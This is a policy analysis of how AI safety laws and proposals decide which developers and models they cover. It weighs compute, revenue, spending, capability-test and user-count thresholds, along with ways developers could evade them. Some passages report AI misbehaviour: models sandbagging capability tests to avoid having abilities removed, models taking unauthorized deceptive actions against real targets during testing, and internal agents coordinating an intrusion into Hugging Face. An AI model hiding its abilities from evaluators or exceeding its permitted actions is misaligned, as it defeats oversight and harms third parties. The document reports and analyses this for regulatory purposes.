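Developers in the lower tier have few obligations. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must do all of this, publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments for each new frontier model.

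New York's RAISE Act originally used a compute-based definition of a large developer. In March 2026 the state replaced that definition with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group that owes the extra duties. Some later summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still mention a $100 million compute-cost test in New York, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no such test.

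Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law with the same compute and revenue figures. The revenue threshold has larger consequences there because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. It becomes a large one if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.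 (A regulator could later raise these figures.)

These amounts are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look beside California's. Spread evenly, $50 million is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the California figure. The $1 billion spending threshold is about $333 million a year.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. A very large developer would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organization, which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

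Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in June. Its rules would cover a developer whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording with no compute test. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They present this as an illustration and say legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

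### Two firms under every test

Dogwood and Elm are hypothetical companies with no affiliates. Dogwood is a laboratory that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years, it earned $60 million, all from AI, and spent $4 billion on AI development. Of those totals, it earned $40 million and spent $2 billion last year, and it plans to spend at least $2 billion this year.

Elm is a business-software company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It has $2 billion in annual revenue, $300 million of it from AI products, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. Over three years, that totals $6 billion in revenue and $4.5 billion in AI research spending.

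| Rule | Test | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | Over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue last calendar year | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Over 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months | Covered | Not covered |
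| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP, over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP, and either over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Over $1 billion AI research spending last calendar year, or planned this year | Covered | Covered |

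Elm earns four times the states' $500 million threshold, but none of the state laws covers it, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, because its model is below 10^26 FLOP. Those rules apply their financial tests only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so the tests can exempt a company from the heavier duties but can't extend coverage to a company below that threshold. Anthropic's proposal covers Elm mainly because the proposal's compute threshold is ten times lower.

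Dogwood, by contrast, used three times the threshold compute for its model, but its revenue last year was only 8% of the states' threshold for a large developer. California would therefore require it to disclose the model's release date and supported languages, but not a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

### "And" versus "or"

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Dogwood spent $4 billion but passed the revenue test by only $10 million. If it had earned $50 million instead of $60 million, a difference equal to 0.25% of its spending, it would have owed only the basic duties. To fail the spending test instead, it would have had to cut more than $3 billion in spending and probably give up its best model.

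The revenue floor seems to add little. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development is no longer a start-up that needs protection, and the sponsors' summary doesn't explain why the heavier duties should apply only if the company also meets a revenue test. If the bill dropped the floor, or required a company to meet only one of the two tests, Dogwood would count as a large developer even with no revenue.

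Anthropic's proposal requires a developer to meet either a revenue test or a spending test, and both hypothetical firms qualify through spending alone. If it required both, neither firm would be covered, because neither has $500 million in AI revenue. Accepting either test also covers more companies that may be harmless, especially since the compute threshold is only 10^25 FLOP, which a great many models will soon exceed. Small developers would then be exempt mainly because they spend less than $1 billion on research.

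### What counts as revenue

The three states count all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained one model above 10^26 FLOP would immediately qualify as a large developer because of its grocery revenue. This seems acceptable while few companies outside the AI industry train such models, and any company that can afford to train one can probably afford to comply.

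Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. For a company that sells little else, such as Anthropic, that is nearly the same as total revenue, but Elm's total revenue is much larger than its AI revenue. If Elm cut its AI research spending to $900 million a year, Anthropic's rules would no longer cover it, because its AI revenue is $300 million. A test of total revenue would still cover it.

AI revenue is also much harder to establish. Suppose Elm adds an AI assistant to a product and raises the price from $30 a month to $35. It could plausibly attribute $5 of each subscription to AI, or all $35, or nothing if it calls the increase an ordinary price rise. A supervisor would need a rule for allocating revenue, and a company near the threshold would prefer whichever method gave the lowest AI revenue.

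A threshold based on total revenue still leaves some room for evasion. Neither New York's definitions nor those in the FRONTIER Act explain "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps 30%. Depending on the contract, the developer may record $600 million in revenue and treat the commission as a cost, or record only the $420 million it receives. The first figure is above California's threshold and the second is below it, though the same people are using the same model. A developer will rarely turn away $180 million of business to avoid some reporting duties, but it could get below the threshold by rewriting a sales contract, which costs very little.

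### What counts as spending

A spending test also has to define when the cost of equipment counts. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion up front for chips that it expects to use for five years. Its accounts would spread that cost over the five years, at $600 million a year. If the developer spends nothing else, a threshold of $1 billion a year would cover it only in the first year if the test counts payments, and never if it counts accounting expense. Anthropic's proposal and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording don't specify which measure to use.

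The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company treats them for tax or financial reporting. If a developer bought $3 billion of chips, the full price would count toward its 36-month total from the date of purchase. But the bill counts only money "attributable to" developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, and chips that train models at night may run them for customers during the day. The bill gives no method for dividing the cost between these uses. If the developer attributed 30% of it to development, it would report $900 million and stay just under the $1 billion threshold.

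A company-wide spending total removes some questions that arise when a law measures a single model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that a developer can avoid oversight of much of its work if the rules count only complete training runs, or leave out repeated computations and discarded branches. A spending total includes failed and abandoned runs because the developer paid for them, whether or not they contributed to the final model.

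### The look-back period

The states measure revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing developer can pass $500 million in revenue months before it counts as a large developer. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $150 million a month from January 2027. Its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in April, but its status that year depends on its 2026 revenue. It becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, after earning $1.8 billion in 2027. Illinois then allows 90 days before the audit duty begins.

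A test recalculated every month over the latest 12 months would cover the same developer on March 1, 2027, ten months sooner. The FRONTIER Act works this way, but with a 36-month window that moves forward on the first of each month. It too allows 90 days, for the developer to publish its safety framework and arrange an audit.

The period also affects how much a firm can gain by delaying revenue. A company heading for $510 million in December could postpone a $15 million contract to January and keep its lighter duties for another year. If the law checked the total every month, the same delay would gain it about a month.

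Companies also stay covered for longer after their spending or revenue falls if the window is long. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that stopped spending could remain covered for up to three years, until its most expensive months dropped out of the total. This seems right, because its models still exist after the spending stops. In California, one calendar year of low revenue is enough to move a developer to the lighter tier.

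Ball and Ramakrishnan deal with the delay by also counting planned spending. A laboratory that budgets $2 billion for its first year would be covered before it trained anything. The supervisor would then need to see budgets and investor presentations and decide what happens when a company changes its plans.

### Laboratories that sell almost nothing

A laboratory like Dogwood can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it has many customers. Revenue tests exempt small companies because they might not be able to afford compliance, but a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year can afford an auditor. A better reason to exempt it is that few people use its models, which leaves fewer opportunities for misuse.

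This does not address risks inside the company, where the state laws are weakest. A lower-tier developer must publish a report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. Only large developers must send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and only they must explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. If Dogwood kept its best model for its own researchers, it would not have to report on that model to California unless a serious safety incident occurred.

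California's legislators knew that they might be leaving out dangerous developers. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required the Attorney General to report to them if less well-funded companies began to pose substantial catastrophic risks, but gave the Attorney General no power to extend the law to those companies. A revenue test also exempts start-ups that have a great deal of money but little revenue. A spending test would distinguish them from start-ups with little money.

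### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should generally decide coverage by looking at the company rather than the model. Their first objection to model-based tests is that the important properties of models keep changing. OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly below the bill's compute threshold. A company that builds such models will still be a large AI company next year, even if its techniques change.

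They also doubt that a law can define where one model ends and another begins, because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. If each new model triggers a disclosure, the law must either require paperwork for trivial changes or define which changes matter, and that definition will soon be outdated. A company-based law could instead require a developer to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

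Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might also do work that normally takes a large model by running hundreds of small ones together, none of them large enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs change more slowly, and regulators approve them one at a time.

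Much of this concerns what a covered company should have to do, not how the law decides which companies are covered. A statute can use a compute threshold to identify developers and then regulate the whole company, including its hiring and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say the design could be a sensible intermediate step. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already partly follow it. The argument for a company-based trigger is strongest for firms like Elm, which spend heavily on AI but have no single model above the threshold.

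Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Newsom, advised against general tests of company size. They pointed out that small organizations such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models, while large companies in other industries might be covered when they were only experimenting with AI. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted this passage against SB 53's revenue test, according to the committee's September analysis. They opposed the bill unless amended, and wanted it to apply to risky models from developers of any size.

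A revenue trigger could cover large companies in other industries. This is of little concern under SB 53, which covers no company below 10^26 FLOP, but it would be a problem for a law that used revenue alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly avoid it by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, so a retailer's total sales would not matter.

A spending test looks at a company's whole budget, but it can still miss small developers because it assumes that dangerous models are expensive. Cedar, the hypothetical firm that found a cheaper training method, would escape a $1 billion spending test as easily as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The companies may change slowly, but if their budgets grow as fast as Epoch AI's median scenario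 assumes, a $1 billion threshold will cover many companies far behind the leaders by 2030.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They would still regulate the largest companies, whose systems may pose unique risks. Covering a cheap model from a small company would require another test, most obviously one based on the model's capabilities.

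## Capability tests and user counts

A US Senate bill from the summer of 2026 would make a capability test compulsory, and an executive order from the same summer already uses the test in a voluntary scheme.

### The Secure A.I. Development Act

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), which Mark Warner introduced on July 21, covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health and safety. It contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending.

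The bill leaves the definition of "high" to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The board would devise the tests, decide which capabilities count, and revisit both periodically. Government bodies would choose some of its members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including people who work with AI developers. Members could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employer. Read strictly, this rule would keep a developer's employee out of most votes on a cutoff, since any cutoff that exempts the employer's models benefits the employer.

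The provider of a frontier model would have to enter it in a public registry before putting it on the market. At least 21 days before the release, the provider would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the software needed to run it. The government could not block the release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

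The words "could be modified" address a weakness of compute thresholds. A developer could not escape coverage by training a model to be bad at hacking if a few days of fine-tuning would restore the skill. But the bill sets no limit on the modification. With enough further training, a skilled team could make almost any large language model dangerous, so the bill, read literally, covers many harmless ones. The board would need to set a limit, such as what ten engineers could do in a month with $1 million of computing. Under the bill, the board would define high performance, but there is no mention of it defining how much modification to allow.

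Software built around a model raises a similar problem. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that products such as OpenAI's Codex are systems that let a model operate a computer, and that rules about models won't cover them. S. 5061 mentions only systems that combine several models. If a single model can break into a network only when connected to a product like Codex, its provider could argue that connecting it is not a modification.

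The provider also makes the first decision about coverage, and the NSA receives a model only after the provider has concluded that the law covers it. If the provider decides the model isn't covered and releases it, NIST's director can refer the case to the Attorney General, but by then the model is on the market. A provider that registers can contest whether it has to, under rules that NIST would write. King & Spalding found no process for settling disagreements over the test results.

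The fine for withholding access starts at $100,000 a day, but before suing, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and its developer isn't sure the law covers it. If the developer can't run its own tests during the NSA's 21 days, waiting costs it $105 million. If it releases the model at once, it loses a similar amount only if it receives a notice and has to withdraw the model and start the 21 days again. With a 30% chance of a notice, the expected cost is about $32 million. A developer in real doubt would therefore do better to release first, and could do so without paying a fine.

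### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Because only cyber capabilities count, the order would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but couldn't hack.

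Designation brings no legal duties. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also rules out reading these provisions as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria narrowly.

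Declining the voluntary review could still do a developer serious harm. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had judged its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for general release and had released Fable 5, essentially the same model with safeguards. Ten days after the order, following reports that users could override the safeguards, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't limit access to US citizens, so it shut off access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The law firm concludes that the threat of sudden controls makes it risky to stay out of the review. But taking part didn't protect Anthropic, which had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it on the risks.

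Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Someone familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption for open models. In mid-October, the public still didn't know which models were covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

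If "state-of-the-art" has its usual meaning, the cutoff is relative. A model that led the field in January would need review, but a rival's equally dangerous model might not need it in September, because better models had appeared by then. A developer could avoid review by staying a few months behind the leaders. S. 5061 avoids this problem because its test is whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks, regardless of what competing models can do.

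### How a capability test works

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order, despite its disclaimers, creates the government benchmark a mandatory regime would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The order's benchmark is secret and the Senate's doesn't exist yet, but a tester must follow much the same steps with any such benchmark.

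The tester first chooses tasks that approximate the harm. For hacking, it might draw 50 tasks at random from a large pool. In each, the model must find and exploit a software flaw. Small puzzles are easy to score but may be poor predictors of whether a model can attack a real network, which has defenders and takes longer to breach.

It then has to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. The tester decides what tools the model gets, how long it can reason, whether its safeguards are on, and how many times it can try. These choices can matter more than the difference between one model and the next. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

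1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that succeeds one time in ten, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Suppose the tester sets the cutoff at 60% of tasks and every task is equally hard for this model. The law then covers the model if the tester allows ten attempts but not if the tester allows five. The right number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can try twenty times overnight, so the success rates over many attempts reflect the threat fairly well. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen can't easily tell good ones from bad, so the rate for one attempt is probably more accurate.

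Finally, the tester compares the score with the cutoff, and the result depends partly on luck. A model that could solve 66% of the tasks in the whole pool has about a 15% chance of scoring below the 60% cutoff on 50 of them. If its developer could take the test three times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, that chance would rise to nearly 40%. The supervisor can reduce this risk by using more tasks, requiring the developer to submit every result, or treating any model within ten points of the cutoff as covered.

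Bommasani and colleagues compare a capability threshold with the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which laboratories enforce through testing. The comparison slightly overstates how reliable AI testing is. Chemists agree on how to measure lead, and the amount in a toy doesn't depend on who measures it, whereas the result of a capability test can depend on who runs it.

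### Late results, weak effort and low scores

Capability results normally come too late to trigger duties during training. A supervisor could test partly trained versions, but under the August framework, according to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints. This makes the score more accurate, since later training can add a good deal of ability, but the company may have been using the model internally for months before anyone outside tests it.

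A low score can also result from weak testing. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it gave them internet access and switched off key safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and some involved fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute hadn't intended this, and its researchers still don't fully understand why the models acted against real targets. A tester that kept the filters on and the internet off would have learned less about what the models could do, and might have reported no concerns.

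Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much a capability test's result can depend on safeguards. The two models are almost the same, but a supervisor testing Fable as an ordinary customer would see it refuse to help with hacking, while one testing Mythos would see it help. If users can override the safeguards, the Mythos score is the better guide to both models. The phrase "could be modified" in S. 5061 would lead to that result, but the public text of the executive order doesn't address the issue.

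A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to want a low score. It can get one without falsifying anything by allowing few attempts, setting a short time limit and leaving the safeguards on. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find no error. The supervisor could prescribe the method in detail, but the method would soon be out of date because developers keep finding new ways to get more from a model. The supervisor could instead run the tests itself. Outsiders can repeat capability tests, which Bommasani and colleagues count as an advantage, whereas a figure for training compute is harder to reproduce.

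Even then, the model may not show what it can do. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. A developer could deliberately do the same. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found in 2024 that some models underperformed at arithmetic without being told to, after reading that their developer would remove the ability if they scored well. Both AI studies were staged experiments, and they don't show that any AI developer has cheated a regulator or how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

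Testers can partly counter this by training the model themselves. In experiments with password-locked models, also from 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability. Testers can't train a model through a chat window, which is a reason to give them the weights, as S. 5061 would do for the NSA. They would also need time, and 21 days isn't long for a team that has never seen the model.

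These weaknesses don't make capability a bad trigger, since even a poor test of hacking ability may predict the risk of hacking better than a precise count of operations. Sexton argues for definitions that officials can update as capabilities change, with training compute as a workable proxy for now. Each weakness lowers a model's score, so a model that scores above the cutoff is probably dangerous, while one that scores below it may be harmless or may not have been tested hard enough. A supervisor should therefore set the cutoff lower than it would if it trusted the scores.

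### Criteria that only some firms have seen

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the executive order's threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others attended a White House meeting in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

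The smaller laboratories object partly because they can't plan for a rule they haven't read. According to Nolan, some also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that publish their weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. If customers treat a review as a seal of quality, a firm may want to be above the threshold rather than below it, as is usual, and rivals already above it gain from keeping the rule secret. Nolan also records the opposite view, that an exemption could help companies catch up with the leaders by sparing them the review.

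More than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, took up the complaint in September. They told Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could let those companies capture the regulator and entrench their models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents at the start of that month (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit but then declined to produce key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

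The government has a case for keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them, and some may describe real weaknesses in American networks. The coalition accepts in its letter that officials may need to withhold some parts. Publishing the kinds of skill tested and the threshold score would reveal much less than publishing the tasks, just as an examination board can publish the syllabus and pass mark but keep the questions secret.

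Secrecy makes avoidance harder, since a firm can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. But the largest developers have had a briefing on the framework, and if officials share the threshold with anyone, it will probably be with them. Secrecy would then prevent avoidance only by firms that officials hadn't briefed. A secret threshold could also hardly work in a compulsory regime, because a court would be reluctant to uphold a fine under a rule the firm couldn't read.

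### Counting users

A law can also base coverage on how many people use a service. This idea comes from the regulation of online platforms, where harm tends to grow with the audience. The table sets out four tests.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The Commission can designate the service as very large, with heavier duties |
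| EU AI Act | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The Act presumes that the model has wide reach, one factor in designation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million average daily users in South Korea, or either of two revenue tests | A foreign firm must appoint a local representative |
| Ball's draft US statute | 25 million average monthly users in the United States | The developer must publish rules for its model's behavior |

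The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. A platform's users include everyone who sees content on it, even without an account. A search engine's users are the people who submit a query and see results. Each service publishes its own count every six months. The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population.

Under the AI Act, a model with 10,000 business users doesn't automatically face the rules on systemic risk. The Commission considers the number when deciding whether to designate a model that the 10^25 FLOP presumption has missed, and Bommasani and colleagues list it beside other criteria such as test results and the size of the training data. The number of people behind 10,000 business users could vary widely, because a bank with 50,000 employees could count as one business user, the same as a two-person design studio.

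South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. A foreign AI company without an office there must appoint a representative if it meets any one of three tests, which use figures for the previous year. One is based on user numbers in the last three months of that year. The other two are total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) and revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million). A company with a popular free chatbot and almost no income therefore still has to appoint someone, whereas the FRONTIER Act's revenue floor would exempt it from that act's heavier duties. The Korean duty is light, though, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid hiring a representative.

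### Whom to count

The German fashion retailer Zalando went to court over its user count. It sells its own stock and also lets other merchants sell through its site, but only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Digital Services Act. Zalando had about 83 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that the Commission should count only those who saw other merchants' goods, a group it estimated at about 31 million from those merchants' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission. Because Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen the merchants' listings, the Commission could treat all 83 million as users of the platform. Zalando said it would appeal.

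The ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that can't separate two groups of users may have to count both. A company can avoid this by setting up its systems to record the difference and then claiming the smaller number.

ChatGPT raises the same problem. It answers some questions by searching the web and others from what the model learned in training, and a person may not notice which. OpenAI reports EU users only for the search feature. It averaged about 41 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold, and about 120 million in the six months to September. The heavier duties apply only if the Commission designates a service that has passed the threshold. When OpenAI published the second figure in October 2025, the Commission said it was assessing the figure.

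A count of everyone who used ChatGPT would be higher than either figure. The Zalando ruling doesn't settle whether the Commission could use that total, since OpenAI evidently can tell which users search. The number of search users also depends on how readily the model searches, which the developer decides. If the developer made the model search less often, the count would fall even if just as many people relied on its answers.

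Dean Ball, who also proposed the company-based spending test with Ramakrishnan, tried to settle some of these points in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The draft counts each US person who starts at least one "authenticated session or API call" in a month. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to the model.) It averages the count over twelve months and combines users across similar products and affiliates, so a developer couldn't divide one chatbot's users among several brands.

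Averaging keeps one busy month from triggering the law, but like the states' look-back on revenue, it delays coverage of fast-growing developers. Suppose a chatbot launches in January and gains 5 million users every month. It has 25 million users in May, but if the months before launch count as zero, its twelve-month average doesn't reach 25 million until November, when it has 55 million. Ball then allows 120 days from the end of that month, so the developer must publish its rules by the end of March. At the same growth rate, the chatbot will have 75 million users by then.

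The word "authenticated" may matter more than the average. People who use a chatbot without signing in don't count, so a developer near 25 million could lower its official total by dropping the sign-in requirement, which would also make its product easier to use. How to count API users is also unclear. When a travel company's app sends a million customers' questions to a model through one account, the model's developer may not know how many people asked them. The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission write rules on how to measure users, and the agency would probably have to address these cases first.

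Ball attaches only one duty to the user count. Developers of products that minors may foreseeably use must publish a document that includes their protections for minors. Whether a developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risks depends on a separate test of $1 billion in research spending over 36 months. This division seems right, because the number of children who might see harmful content grows with the audience, while a single customer is enough for a serious cyberattack.

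### Models with no users to count

User counts miss models that a laboratory uses only in-house. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nolan, citing an account of a talk by two OpenAI security researchers, traces the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then exchanged partial exploits and divided up the work. The unreleased model had no public users, so its count would have been zero under every test in the table while it was involved in an attack on another company.

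S. 5061 has the same gap, despite its capability trigger, because its duties begin only when a provider is about to put a model on the market. The administration's framework may go slightly further. Nolan reports that it would hold a submitted model in a secure environment and limit employees' access during the 30-day review. This would restrict in-house use for a month at the end of development, but submission would be voluntary.

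User counts also don't work for downloadable models. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run a copy without an account, and as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the developer may not know how many people do. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because a hosting company might download a model once and serve it to 30 million people, while one programmer's automated software might download it a thousand times in a week. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments monitor the market in other ways. Hosting companies could report how many people use each model they run, but those reports would miss people who run a model on their own machines.

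## Splitting training into separate runs or models

A compute threshold applies to a total, so a developer may be able to avoid it by dividing training into parts that the law counts separately. It could divide training by stage (a first run followed by more training), by model (several smaller models instead of one large one) or by site (one run spread over several data centers). California's SB 53, the federal FRONTIER Act and the European Commission's guidelines all add together the compute used in different stages, with some gaps, but mostly don't combine the compute of separate models. Spreading a run over several sites doesn't change the total under any of them.

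### Stages of one model

A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and improve it afterwards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how this might have worked under President Biden's executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer that trained a new model from scratch with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report it. If it kept training an older model instead, the original run and the new work could each stay below 10^26 FLOP, even if together they exceeded it.

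Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they found a statistically significant gain in performance. A minimum like this spares developers from adding up trivial changes, but it also gives them a second threshold to stay under. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then add 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4%, without the addition counting, even though the true total would be 1.03 × 10^26. The minimum might also have excluded the extra training of OpenAI's o1, if Epoch AI is right that it took less than 10% of the original compute.

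SB 53 sets no minimum percentage, but a developer might argue that its phrase "other material modifications" means fine-tuning counts only when it is material.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has nearly the same rule but uses the term "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights. This definition doesn't suit a rule about counting compute, because more training doesn't necessarily change how a developer deploys a model, and a model still below 10^26 FLOP isn't a frontier model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should count anyway, because the bill names them, but a developer could argue that other methods, such as adding parameters to a trained model and training it further, don't count. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's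 *US HB9925* (2026), and they could still correct the definition.

The European Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that a developer's further work on its own model never creates a new one. Another company that modifies the model faces a different test. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning over the next year, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold. For this reason, the Commission's guidelines tell developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

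If a developer builds a new model from an old one's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the new model's total, even if the new model has a different name. Whether training after release counts is less clear. An explanatory passage in the AI Act refers to work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that later training is excluded, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

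Exemptions for free resources create another gap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would exclude the compute behind open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the amount may be unknown. A developer could then publish its own half-finished model and exclude the compute used to train it. To prevent this, the paper suggests counting the compute behind anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. The European guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data without specifying who must have published it, so a developer could apparently publish its own synthetic training data and exclude the compute used to generate it, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

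### Stopping a run early

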